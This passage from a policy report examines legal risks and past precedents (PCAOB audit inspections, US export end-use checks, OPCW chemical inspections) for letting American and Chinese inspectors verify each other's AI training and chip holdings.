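If China's leadership wanted to admit American inspectors, it could probably remove the legal obstacles faster than Washington could for Chinese inspectors. The Communist Party controls the ministries, the courts and the body that ratifies treaties, so nothing like the Wolf Amendment would stand in the way. Beijing long cited secrecy to deny American inspectors access to Chinese companies' audit papers, but it granted access in 2022. Chinese law therefore explains why a company would turn away an inspector without official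 backing, but a refusal by the state would be a political choice.

Permission from Beijing would protect an American inspector less than it appears to. The Ministry of Commerce is responsible for technology, the Cyberspace Administration for data and the secrecy bureau for secrets, but the Ministry of State Security judges whether somebody has been spying. Zhong Lun's *Navigating China's National Security Compliance* describes the state security organs as both an administrative enforcer and a criminal investigator. Local offices hold much of their power. With the approval of a city-level chief, officers can examine a suspect's electronic equipment (Article 25 of the Counter-Espionage Law) or search the suspect (Article 28). A provincial office can stop a suspect from leaving the country (Article 33). The 2023 revision added several of these measures, though Hogan Lovells observes that most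 already existed in other Chinese laws. A clear order from the national leadership would restrain a security office in Hangzhou, but the inspector would have to trust that the office had received the order and that it was still in force.

A permit also cannot list everything an inspector will learn. A technician might mention over lunch, without approval, that the provincial government rents two of the halls. Under a 2001 Supreme People's Court interpretation, passing unmarked information abroad can be a crime if the person knew, or should have known, that it concerned national security. If the security service opens a case, secrecy officials assess whether the information was a state secret or intelligence (Article 38). By then, the inspector may already have written it down. A careful agreement could reduce the danger by fixing the questions in advance and giving inspectors immunity from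 arrest, as agreements on chemical and nuclear inspections do.

### The consultants and the drug inspectors

Three cases from 2023 show what can happen to people who collect information for foreigners without such an agreement. In March the authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies' backgrounds, and detained all five of its Chinese employees there. That summer the city's statistics bureau imposed penalties of about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million) on the firm for conducting surveys without approval. The employees stayed in detention until March 2025, when Mintz said all of them were free.

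In April police questioned staff at the Shanghai office of Bain, an American management consultancy, and reportedly took computers and phones. Bain said it was cooperating, and it continued to work in China. No charges became public.

In May, state television showed security officers raiding several offices of Capvision, a consultancy that arranges paid conversations between investors and industry experts. The broadcaster accused the company of helping foreign clients obtain sensitive information, and reported that a researcher at a state-owned company had received six years in prison for supplying secrets and intelligence. Capvision promised to put national security first and tighten its internal checks.

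All three raids took place before the wider definition of espionage came into force, so the authorities did not need it to act. The known penalty against Mintz was for working without permission, which a state-approved inspector would have, and this supports the view that approval is the deciding factor. The cases also show that Chinese staff bear the most serious risk, since Mintz was fined but its Chinese employees were detained for two years. Capvision's business, in which an outsider asks a Chinese specialist how something works, is close to what the engineer would be doing with the training logs.

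Drug inspections are a closer comparison, because the visitors are officials and the factories want them to come. A Chinese factory that makes medicines for Europe needs a certificate from European inspectors, who walk through the plant, photograph equipment and copy production records. In 2024 news organisations reported that some inspectors, chiefly Germans, were refusing to travel because they feared arrest under the revised espionage law. Their fear was not based on any actual arrest of an inspector. Regulators had already extended many expiring certificates through 2024 and had learned during the pandemic to assess factories remotely, which helped keep the medicines coming.

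American drug inspectors worked under the same Chinese espionage law and resumed their visits in 2023. In 2025 their agency, the Food and Drug Administration, said it would carry out more unannounced inspections abroad. The law evidently does not stop every foreign official from inspecting a Chinese factory. But an AI inspectorate would need volunteers with rare skills, and a few refusals could leave it short of inspectors.

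Americans have some reason to hesitate. In 2025 China stopped an employee of the US Patent and Trademark Office, who was visiting privately, from leaving the country. He had reportedly not mentioned his government job on his visa application. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) notes the case of Min Zin, an American expert on Myanmar whom China arrested in June 2026 on national security grounds and whom Washington considers wrongfully detained. Neither was covered by an inspection agreement. Immunity would help, but the two governments could disagree about its limits. In December 2018 China detained Michael Kovrig, a Canadian diplomat on leave, nine days after Canada arrested a Huawei executive. China denied that he had immunity and freed him almost three years later, on the day the executive was released.

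### The Chinese staff who would answer the questions

Chinese staff who explain the logs to the American inspector also face legal risk, and they remain in China after the inspector goes home. As written, the Counter-Espionage Law leaves them fairly safe, because it punishes people who help a spy only if they know that the person is spying. Export rules are a greater worry, since a technician could explain more than the license allows.

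A regulation in force since 15 September 2026 adds to that worry. The authorities can stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (Article 4, in Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). The article sets no maximum length for this ban, although it limits two other exit bans to three years. Officials need not tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security (Article 6). The host company also takes on a risk, because whoever writes a foreign visitor's letter of invitation is responsible for its truth (Article 3).

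The new rules partly give existing practice a legal basis. CISTEC points to reports that in March, months before the regulation existed, China barred Manus's chief executive from leaving the country. China's internet regulator said in September that the measures target people involved in illegal activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News. An engineer with official permission to speak to an American would fit neither description, and could be at risk if the authorities later took a different view of the permission.

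China has also been restricting what its AI specialists can tell foreigners when they travel. The State Secrets Law already requires people who handle secrets to get approval before going abroad, and limits their travel and employment for a period after they leave the job (Articles 45 and 46). Private AI companies were long free of such controls. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, partly because they might reveal China's progress in AI. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards.

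The advice has since become a system of permits. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) summarises two Bloomberg reports. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that top AI staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies needed approval to go abroad, and in September that the requirement had spread to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short holidays. Officials said the aim was to stop key knowledge from leaking to other countries. According to 吳's sources, travel is not completely banned, but the list of people who need approval will probably grow.

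Beijing worries about what a DeepSeek researcher might say on holiday, and it will worry more about an American inspector who questions that researcher in the office for a month. The travel permits would also affect which inspectors China sent to Texas. The people best able to spot a false training log are those who train large models themselves, and Beijing is now more reluctant to let them out of the country than anyone else. It could approve their trips or send officials from government institutes, who know fewer Chinese secrets but would be easier for an American company to fool.

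## American audit inspectors in Hong Kong since 2022

In 2022 China let inspectors from the American Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) read accounting firms' files. It had withheld these files for more than a decade, partly on the grounds that they might contain state secrets. The inspections were still going on four years later.

A company that sells shares on an American exchange must publish yearly accounts, and an independent accounting firm, the auditor, must check them. The auditor records that check in its work papers, which include bank confirmations, contracts, notes of conversations with managers, and the reasoning behind each judgement. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation, in 2002 to check the auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market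 regulator, oversees it. PCAOB inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the work papers and question the staff to see whether the auditor had enough evidence to approve the accounts. They do this in more than 50 jurisdictions.

### Why China refused

By the PCAOB's count, 15 accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong signed audits for 192 companies in the 13 months to the end of 2021. Those companies were worth about $1.7 trillion. The board had been trying to inspect mainland firms since 2007 without success. It had inspected a few small firms in Hong Kong but lost access there after 2010.

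Chinese authorities cited the state secrets law, among other grounds, against the inspections (DLA Piper, 2022). The worry had some basis, since an oil company's work papers may describe its reserves and a bank's may show loans to weapons makers. Sovereignty was also a concern. A 2009 rule required Chinese regulators to take the lead in any foreign on-site inspection, and since March 2020 the Securities Law has barred foreign regulators from collecting evidence in China directly.

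Beijing never refused access outright, but said it had to come under a cooperation agreement. The PCAOB complained in December 2021 that Chinese authorities "persistently" took positions that kept such agreements from being finished or carried out. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the SEC's counterpart, replied on the website of China's State Council that this account was not objective and left out China's own efforts.

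*US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement* (Sassi, Hung and Leung, 2022) dates the stalemate over audit papers from 2012, when the SEC brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the five largest accounting firms for not handing them over. The firms said that Chinese law forbade it. In 2014 an SEC judge ordered a six-month ban for four of them, and the next year those four settled for $500,000 each. US regulators still could not get the papers of most Chinese companies.

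The politics in Washington changed after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed in April 2020 that staff had invented about 2.2 billion yuan (roughly $310 million) of sales. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law that December. If the PCAOB found for three years running that a foreign government was preventing full inspections, the SEC had to ban trading in the shares of companies that used the affected auditors. Mayer Brown's *PCAOB Secures Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Audit Firms* (2022) explains that the ban would also have covered trading outside the exchanges. The SEC could not waive it for the sake of a summit or a trade deal.

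The PCAOB made its first finding against China in December 2021, which started the three-year period. A year later, the SEC's list of companies at risk had 173 names, including Alibaba, Baidu and JD.com, according to China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records*.

China began making concessions within months. In April 2022 the CSRC proposed dropping the rule that its own staff should lead foreign inspections, and began passing on documents for three investigations that the PCAOB had opened in March. On 12 August five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, and two weeks later the regulators reached a deal.

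### What the two sides agreed

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's Ministry of Finance signed a Statement of Protocol on 26 August 2022, along with one agreement on inspections and another on investigations. They have not published the text, as Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* notes. Each side issued its own summary, and the summaries differ slightly.

According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the agreement gives the board "sole discretion" over which firms, audits and suspected violations it examines, without consulting Chinese authorities. The Chinese summary refers to communication beforehand, according to a side-by-side comparison by Hogan Lovells. The two accounts could both be true, since in the first round the board chose its targets alone, then told the Chinese authorities and the firms so that the audit papers could be retrieved.

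The SEC said that nobody may withhold or redact anything in the audit papers "for any reason", a line that Davis Polk quotes, and that the PCAOB may share what it learns with the SEC. According to the Chinese account, reported by China Daily (2022), the papers reach the American inspectors through Chinese regulators. So Chinese officials can see what the inspectors requested and read it before they do, but may not remove anything.

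The inspectors may see restricted data, such as people's names and identity numbers, on a "view only" basis, which means they read the full page but don't take a copy away. The PCAOB had already used this method in other countries, according to Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* (2022).

The inspectors may also question anyone who worked on an audit they have chosen. In the Chinese version, Chinese officials "take part in and assist in" these interviews. An accountant will probably speak more carefully to an American with a Chinese regulator in the room. The regulator's presence also protects the accountant, because the authorities can less easily say afterwards that the conversation was unauthorised. The PCAOB can bring its own stenographers to formal testimony, so it doesn't depend on anyone else's record.

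Zou (2022) reports that the agreement lets either country inspect accounting firms in the other's jurisdiction. China has had little use for this right, however, because American companies don't raise money on the Shanghai or Shenzhen exchanges.

The differences between the summaries probably helped. American officials could tell Congress that they had complete access and had consulted nobody, while Chinese officials could tell their public that every document had gone through the Chinese side.

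### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB sent 32 people to Hong Kong in September 2022, according to Winston & Strawn's *PCAOB Resets the Clock on Delisting for China-Based Companies*, and they stayed for nine weeks. They inspected two firms, PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong and KPMG Huazhen. KPMG Huazhen is based on the mainland, so its audit papers had to be available in Hong Kong. Mainland China still required a long quarantine for foreign arrivals that autumn, which was one practical reason to hold the inspections in Hong Kong.

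According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the board tested the agreement by choosing the kinds of audits that China had refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. It started with five audits, then added two in which the firm had done part of the work for another auditor, and an eighth after one of the firms disclosed something new on the first day. The late additions were a useful test because nobody in Beijing could have prepared those files months ahead.

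The board submitted its list of witnesses on 22 August, four days before the signing, and finished taking their testimony on 11 November, as planned. The inspectors asked for copies of documents twice, halfway through and at the end, and Chinese authorities met both deadlines. The board reported that China had withheld nothing. The CSRC described the same inspections as a joint effort in which the Americans obtained documents through Chinese regulators (Futu, *A spokesman for the China Securities Regulatory Commission answers reporters*).

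On 15 December the board voted to withdraw its 2021 finding, which reset the three-year clock. Its chair, Erica Williams, said the access was possible only because of the leverage Congress had created, and warned that the vote was not "a clean bill of health" for the firms (PCAOB 2022). Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said China had complied "at least in 2022", in remarks reproduced by CCH. Later that month, Congress shortened the clock from three years to two.

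The PCAOB had reasons to call the test a success, because it had negotiated the agreement itself and a failure would have hurt American shareholders as well as Chinese companies. The inspectors' findings make the verdict more believable, since files that China had cleaned up for the Americans would presumably have looked better. The reports, published in May 2023, recorded serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four PricewaterhouseCoopers audits. Such a deficiency means that the auditor approved the accounts without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been right. Prentice and Price, reporting for Reuters, noted that the two firms audited 40 percent of the market, and that such results are common when the board first gains access to a country.

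### From Hong Kong to Shanghai

The 2023 round covered the Chinese units of PricewaterhouseCoopers, EY and Deloitte, with three or four clients at each, according to the Taipei Times (2023). The board aimed to have inspected the auditors of 99 percent of the market by value.

The board has since penalized several audit firms. In November 2023 PricewaterhouseCoopers' mainland and Hong Kong firms paid a combined $7 million in penalties after more than 1,000 of their staff had cheated on internal training tests. In July 2025 the board revoked the registration of Centurion ZD, a small Hong Kong firm, over its audits of Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). In 2026 it sanctioned another Hong Kong firm, Zhen Hui, where every audit the inspectors had examined was deficient, according to Thomson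 Reuters' *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January*.

Critics in the United States think this is too little. In the partisan newsletter *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?*, amuseonx counts seven published inspection reports in three years against 47 registered firms in China. The SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, according to Roland (2026), *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*. Atkins promised to find out whether competent auditors, working under American rules, had "robust access" to the Chinese companies. This concern, unlike the old complaint, is about what the auditors can see. Inspectors have full access to the auditor's file, but its reliability depends on what the company showed the auditor.

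In October 2026 the board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. He watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai and, on October 14, met the head of the CSRC and a vice minister of finance in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes the trip as the first to the mainland by a head of the board since cooperation began, and reports the American position that standards in China would be no lower than elsewhere. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) presents the visit as part of an effort to preserve the agreement.

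The first American inspectors worked in Hong Kong, which has a separate legal system. Later inspectors worked in Shanghai, where the revised espionage law applies in full, and they kept coming during the tariff war of 2025.

### What carries over to AI

A supporter of AI inspections can point to how quickly China dropped its firm refusal. The agreement came eight months after the PCAOB's first finding, and China then handed over complete papers on state-owned companies that it had called too sensitive to show, without having to repeal its secrecy laws. It also accepted arrangements that an AI agreement could copy almost word for word: the visitors choose the target, they can add another on the day, a host official sits in on interviews, and the visitors keep their own record.

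View-only access would suit some AI inspections very well. It protects personal data because the harm comes from carrying off many records, and it would protect model weights and the serial numbers of 100,000 chips for the same reason. The host could store a sealed copy of the serial numbers on site for the inspectors to use at their next visit. View-only access would do little to protect training code, because an inspector can remember the ideas in it.

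The first argument against treating the audit inspections as a precedent for AI is that the United States would have less leverage. In the audit dispute, Chinese companies wanted American investors' money and were about to lose it. Alibaba and Baidu, two of the companies on the SEC's list, also build AI models, so the threat of a trading ban could still influence them to some extent. It would not influence Huawei, a leading Chinese maker of AI chips, which has no shares on any exchange. Washington's more obvious source of leverage in AI is the sale of advanced chips. But it already withholds most of the best ones, so it would have to offer them as a reward, and many in Congress would object.

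Beijing also had ways to keep its secrets that it would not have in an AI inspection. The five state-owned companies that announced their departure in August 2022 took their future audits out of the board's reach. Under Chinese rules in force since March 2023, a company also needs official approval before it gives its auditor anything that contains state secrets. China could promise that nobody would redact the audit papers, because companies could keep secrets out of them in the first place. The same filter would defeat an AI agreement, because inspectors couldn't tell from the logs whether a company had kept to a limit if it could leave out its most sensitive training runs.

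The PCAOB's inspectors sat with accountants and read about completed transactions. They never needed to enter the companies whose accounts were in question. The closest equivalent in AI would be checking chip invoices, electricity bills and contracts for data-center space, which would give an inspector a fair idea of how much computing a company had bought. The precedent is strong for that kind of inspection, but it is a much weaker guide to whether China would let an American into the server hall or show them the training code.

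China's AI companies have recently been wary of much less intrusive contact. In July 2026 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou and could not get meetings with some leading technology companies. Razdan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that observers saw the refusal as a new approach to technology diplomacy. The state-run China Economic Net mocked the visitors in *The Uninvited Inspectors* (王, 2026), which recalled that the commission had urged tighter export controls the year before. The comparison is imperfect because the commission had no agreement behind it and nothing to offer, and a company gains little by briefing people who want to cut off its chip supply. Three months after the visit, American audit inspectors were working in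 Shanghai with the Chinese government's help.

The audit case offers almost no guidance on whether the United States would accept Chinese inspectors. Washington gave up very little to get its inspectors in, because the reciprocal right to inspect in the United States was worth so little to China. In an AI agreement, China would want to use that right, and American companies would have to open their records to Chinese inspectors.

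## American export officers checking goods in China

The audit inspectors read files about Chinese companies, while export control officers from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security go into Chinese factories and laboratories to look at equipment. These visits, called end-use checks, are meant to confirm that a foreign buyer has the American goods it ordered and uses them as it promised. They are the closest thing the United States already does in China to counting chips in a data center.

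### How a check works

Specialists at the Bureau choose the site by searching shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky sales. They notify the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges the visit through the American embassy, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). Officers visit either before the Bureau grants a license, to find out whether the buyer is genuine, or after the goods have arrived.

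On site, the officer asks to see the goods, or documents that show where they went. The officer then recommends a rating, which a supervisor in the Bureau confirms or changes. A "favorable" rating closes the case. An "unfavorable" rating means there are signs that the buyer misused the goods or passed them on, and it should lead to an investigation. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because nobody could find the company at its address or its government never agreed to a date.

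An unverified rating can put the buyer on the Bureau's public Unverified List. American firms may still sell to a listed company, but they can't use license exceptions, and even for goods that need no license they must first get a signed statement about how the company will use them. Listing can be costly. The Bureau added 33 Chinese parties in February 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 33 Chinese Entities Now on Unverified List*. Shares in one of them, the drug manufacturer WuXi Biologics, lost more than a fifth of their value in a day, although the company said the only goods at issue were controllers and filters for its production equipment.

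In China, the visits take place under a 2004 agreement with the Ministry of Commerce. The agreement is classified, according to a summary by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, so outsiders can't read its terms on advance notice or escorts. Chinese officials probably accompany the American officer, since the visit needs their government's cooperation.

### The 2004 understanding

American officials had fallen far behind on checks in China before the agreement. In 2002 congressional auditors counted 700 overdue checks and found that the officials had never checked any chip-making equipment there, according to USINFO (2002), a State Department news service.

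The two commerce ministries agreed on procedures for the checks in April 2004. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004) presented them as an exchange in which the United States could check on goods and, in turn, sell China more high technology. USINFO (2004) reported that in October Kenneth Juster, who ran the Bureau, said the visits were going ahead without "any resistance" and had found no misuse.

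Some of the later failures were American. In March 2006 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for China Need to Be Strengthened* reported that nobody had carried out the post-shipment checks required by five licenses. It recommended that the Bureau have its own enforcement staff track such conditions.

The agreement was also narrower than Washington wanted. Under a program for trusted buyers, the Bureau let five Chinese companies import certain goods without a license for each shipment, and planned to review their sites instead. China had not agreed to those reviews, so the Bureau tried to use the 2004 procedures. FreightWaves' *GAO calls on Commerce to suspend VEU program* explains that visits under the 2004 agreement required an End-User Statement, which buyers obtain from the Chinese ministry, but the program was meant to spare trusted buyers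 that paperwork. The agreement apparently let officers follow particular shipments that the ministry had already approved on paper, but gave them no general right to inspect a company.

### Penalizing companies for their government's delay

Matthew Axelrod, who then headed the Bureau's enforcement arm, testified that by October 2022 China had not allowed a check for more than two years (Axelrod 2023, *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod*). On 7 October, the day the Bureau announced sweeping limits on chip sales to China, he set two deadlines. If a government had not allowed a check within 60 days of the request, the Bureau could put the company to be checked on the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it could begin moving the company to the Entity List. Companies on that list can receive American goods only under license, which the Bureau often refuses.

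A Chinese company could now lose its American suppliers because officials in Beijing had not answered a letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List; Clarifications to Activities and Criteria* (2022) acknowledges that this may happen to a company for reasons "outside of its own control". The same rule added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List and removed nine. *New BIS Policy Cracks Down on Uncooperative Foreign Governments* (Edwards, 2022) notes that the Bureau did not say which of the 31 were listed because of Chinese obstruction.

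Pan reported in the South China Morning Post that November that Chinese companies had soon begun approaching the American embassy to ask for checks. On 16 December the Bureau took 26 Chinese parties off the list after successful visits. The threat of penalties explains the change better than China's strict pandemic rules, which may have caused some of the earlier delay but were mostly still in force when the visits resumed. Russia, by contrast, blocked checks of nine companies, and the Bureau moved all nine to the Entity List. Heavy sanctions had already cut Russian buyers off from most American technology, so they had little more to lose.

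The 26 Chinese organizations, listed in the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022), include an engine maker, several optics firms, ShanghaiTech University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Chemistry. American officers have therefore completed checks on state research institutes as well as commercial buyers.

Passing a check did not always protect a company from other restrictions. One of the 26 was Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which builds machines for printing circuits onto chips. It joined the Entity List on the day it left the Unverified List, for reasons unrelated to blocked checks, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022). A Chinese AI company might reasonably doubt that it would gain anything from admitting an American inspector if Washington could still restrict it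 the same day.

### The visits since 2022

Axelrod counted more than 90 completed checks in China in the first seven months of the policy. Another Bureau official put the first-year total at over 130, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). If both counts are right, the pace fell from about 13 checks a month to about eight over the next five months, perhaps because the officers had cleared the backlog.

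In August 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed another 27 Chinese parties from its Unverified List, according to its *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023). Days later in Beijing, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Chinese officials how she expected end-use checks to work and refused to ease limits on advanced technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China* (2023).

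The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) gives a longer series of the number of checks of delivered goods that the Bureau approved for mainland China and Hong Kong combined. The last column is the year's total exports divided by the number of approved checks.

| Fiscal year (to 30 September) | Checks approved | Exports per check |
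|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 10,300 |

The early rows don't necessarily contradict Axelrod, who said that China allowed no checks in those years, because a visit approved in Washington may not have taken place promptly, and some of the checks were in Hong Kong. The last column makes coverage look worse than it is, because most exports are ordinary goods that nobody would want to inspect.

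The same audit found 99 checks still open in the Bureau's records, some for years. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, which covered goods worth $1.75 million. For 13 others with unsatisfactory results, specialists had not put the Chinese parties on the internal watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The auditors blamed weak supervision at the Bureau and did not attribute the missed visits to Chinese refusals, so inspectors can leave a right of entry partly unused even when China respects it.

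The series ends in September 2024, before the tariff war of 2025, so it doesn't show whether China kept admitting officers at the same rate. The Bureau evidently expects the program to continue, because in May 2026 it promised the auditors regular internal reports on the results of its checks. The program has few officers. In about 2023 the Bureau had them in seven places, including Beijing and Hong Kong, and was adding Helsinki and Taiwan, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Touts Enforcement Collaboration Expansion*. If the Beijing and Hong Kong posts had handled all 238 checks approved for 2023, each would have made more than two visits a week, whereas inspecting a large training cluster could take a team days.

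### Nvidia's chips

The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell some AI chips to China, first the H20 and later the more powerful H200, in return for a share of the revenue. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favors tighter controls, objects that parts of China's defense industry have sought a chip model that the administration approved. That gives the United States a reason to check where the chips end up.

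The published conditions rely on paperwork or on checks in the United States, and do little to send anyone to inspect chips abroad. The January 2026 rule that opened the H200 to case-by-case review requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before shipment, and requires Chinese buyers to have adequate security procedures. The November rule on chips abroad requires exporters and data centers to investigate their customers' ownership, which the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "robust due diligence".

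An individual license could still contain an inspection clause without the public knowing, because American law keeps licensing information confidential. The Bureau wouldn't strictly need such a clause, since it selects both licensed and unlicensed exports for checks. But its officer would need Beijing's cooperation to reach the chips, and a visit would cover only the chips in that sale. Some members of Congress would prefer chips that report their own location, but Chinese officials suspect this feature could serve as a back door.

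### China's claims over its own exports

China now has similar powers on paper. Its 2020 Export Control Law requires officials to assess and verify who uses controlled Chinese goods abroad and for what. The detailed rules, translated in CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls*, took effect in December 2024 and created a Watch List much like the American Unverified List. The Ministry of Commerce can list a foreign buyer that doesn't cooperate with verification in time. Exporters then lose simplified licensing for sales to that buyer and must submit a risk assessment. According to the Japanese firm TIMEWELL, the ministry added 40 Japanese organisations to the list in two batches in 2026.

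Rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets for motors and weapons, give China far more leverage than most of its exports. After Beijing began requiring export licenses for several of them in April 2025, foreign manufacturers complained that the ministry demanded production details and customer lists. That October, Beijing announced controls on some foreign-made products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended those controls the next month as part of a trade truce. TIMEWELL says the two sides have extended the truce to January 2027.

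There is no well-known case of a Chinese export official inspecting an American factory under these rules, but China's drug regulator has inspected American factories. In March 2020 China suspended imports of the cancer drug Abraxane because of problems the regulator had found at a plant in the United States. The plant's owner had accepted the inspection as a condition of selling in China, much as Chinese buyers accept American export officers. Washington has therefore tolerated Chinese government inspectors on American soil, at least where the product was medicine and an American company stood to gain.

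### What an AI agreement could borrow

A chip count would require little more of a Chinese company than an end-use check does. In an end-use check, an officer finds the goods, compares them with the records and leaves. China has allowed this at factories, universities and state laboratories. Officers accredited as diplomats are immune from arrest. The United States could accredit AI inspectors in the same way if China agreed, and immunity would address much of the fear that kept some German drug inspectors at home.

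The 60-day deadline was an improvement on two years of waiting, but AI inspections would need a much shorter one. The training run in section 1 lasts 100 days, so more than half of it could be over before an officer arrived. A company with two months' warning could also bring chips back from another site. Audit inspectors in Hong Kong, by contrast, could add a file during their visit.

End-use checks also cover only goods that America supplied. A seller can plausibly claim an interest in where its goods end up, and China accepted that claim in 2004 because it wanted to buy more. Huawei's Chinese-made chips fall outside this arrangement, and their share of Chinese clusters will grow as long as Washington restricts exports of American chips. An inspector in Hangzhou who could count only Nvidia chips would underestimate the total by an unknown amount.

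## International chemical and nuclear inspectors in both countries

Since the late 1990s, the United States and China have also admitted inspectors who come from many countries and work for an international body. American export officers, by contrast, check only American goods and report to Washington. The international inspectors' main employer is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 members that came into force in April 1997. The treaty covers ordinary factories as well as weapons, because some chemicals used in ink, plastics or pesticides can also be used to make poison gas. Members declare the plants that handle such chemicals, and the OPCW sends inspectors to check the declarations.

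### The visits so far

China had received 710 OPCW inspections by March 2025, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The State Council Information Office's white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), gives a total of 701 by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial sites. Many of the others concerned chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War, which Beijing is keen for foreigners to see. China's delegation to the OPCW said in its *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation During the General Debate* (2025) that China had received 33 industry inspections a year for three consecutive years, and that none had raised an issue needing further attention.

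The United States opened military sites too, because it had a large stockpile of chemical weapons to destroy. OPCW staff continuously monitored several of the destruction plants. At the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky, a team escorted by a Defense Department agency spent three days in April 2021 accounting for every chemical weapon in storage, according to Garrard Central Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Inspection A Success*. The United States finished destroying the stockpile by July 2023, according to OPCW (2023). These visits are an impressive precedent for access, but they covered obsolete weapons that the United States wanted to be rid of, while AI companies want to keep their best models.

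Inspectors first visited American chemical companies only in May 2000, because Congress didn't pass the necessary law until October 1998 and the Commerce Department then had to write the rules. The hundredth industry inspection took place in 2008. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2008) said that no company had reported losing confidential business information.

### Chinese inspectors in America, and Americans in China

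The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't stop a Chinese citizen from joining a routine inspection in the United States, or an American from joining one in China. The OPCW has employed inspectors from both countries, but no well-known public record shows where each of them worked. Inspection reports are confidential, and the inspectors' names go to the host government and the site. A Chinese inspector probably worked in the United States at some point during the years when OPCW staff monitored the plants destroying American chemical weapons, but this is a guess.

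Title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, requires the president to report to Congress each year on who inspected sites in the United States, how many inspectors the government barred, and any suspected industrial espionage. The report has classified and unclassified versions.

Either government could have kept the other's nationals out without a public dispute. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the OPCW to send every member the names, nationalities and qualifications of proposed inspectors. A member can reject anyone on the list within 30 days without giving a reason. It can also object to an inspector later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the host can't remove anyone from the team.

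This is a sensible way to handle suspicion, since a host can refuse an inspector it distrusts but can't use the refusal to delay an inspection. The rule would have to change for an agreement between only two states. The OPCW can replace a rejected Chinese inspector with a Brazilian, but China could only propose another Chinese citizen, whom the United States could also reject. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to accept enough inspectors for the system to work, and a two-state agreement would probably have to set a minimum number.

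### What American law adds

Under the 1998 law, the president must give "great weight" when deciding whether to object to an inspector to a reasonable belief that the person has belonged to a group involved in terrorism, has done something that would be a felony in the United States, or would pose a risk to the country's security or economic well-being. Nationality is not on the list, and in 1997 the Senate voted against requiring the president to reject all inspectors from certain countries, including those that Washington listed as sponsors of terrorism. But the last ground is broad enough that a president who thought any Chinese citizen might have to help Chinese intelligence could reject every Chinese inspector, and no court could review the decision.

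An FBI agent must accompany each inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Officials from the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not join the team, so companies can admit weapons inspectors without worrying that the visit will lead to an environmental or safety fine. An AI law could similarly reassure companies by keeping out officials who enforce copyright or competition law.

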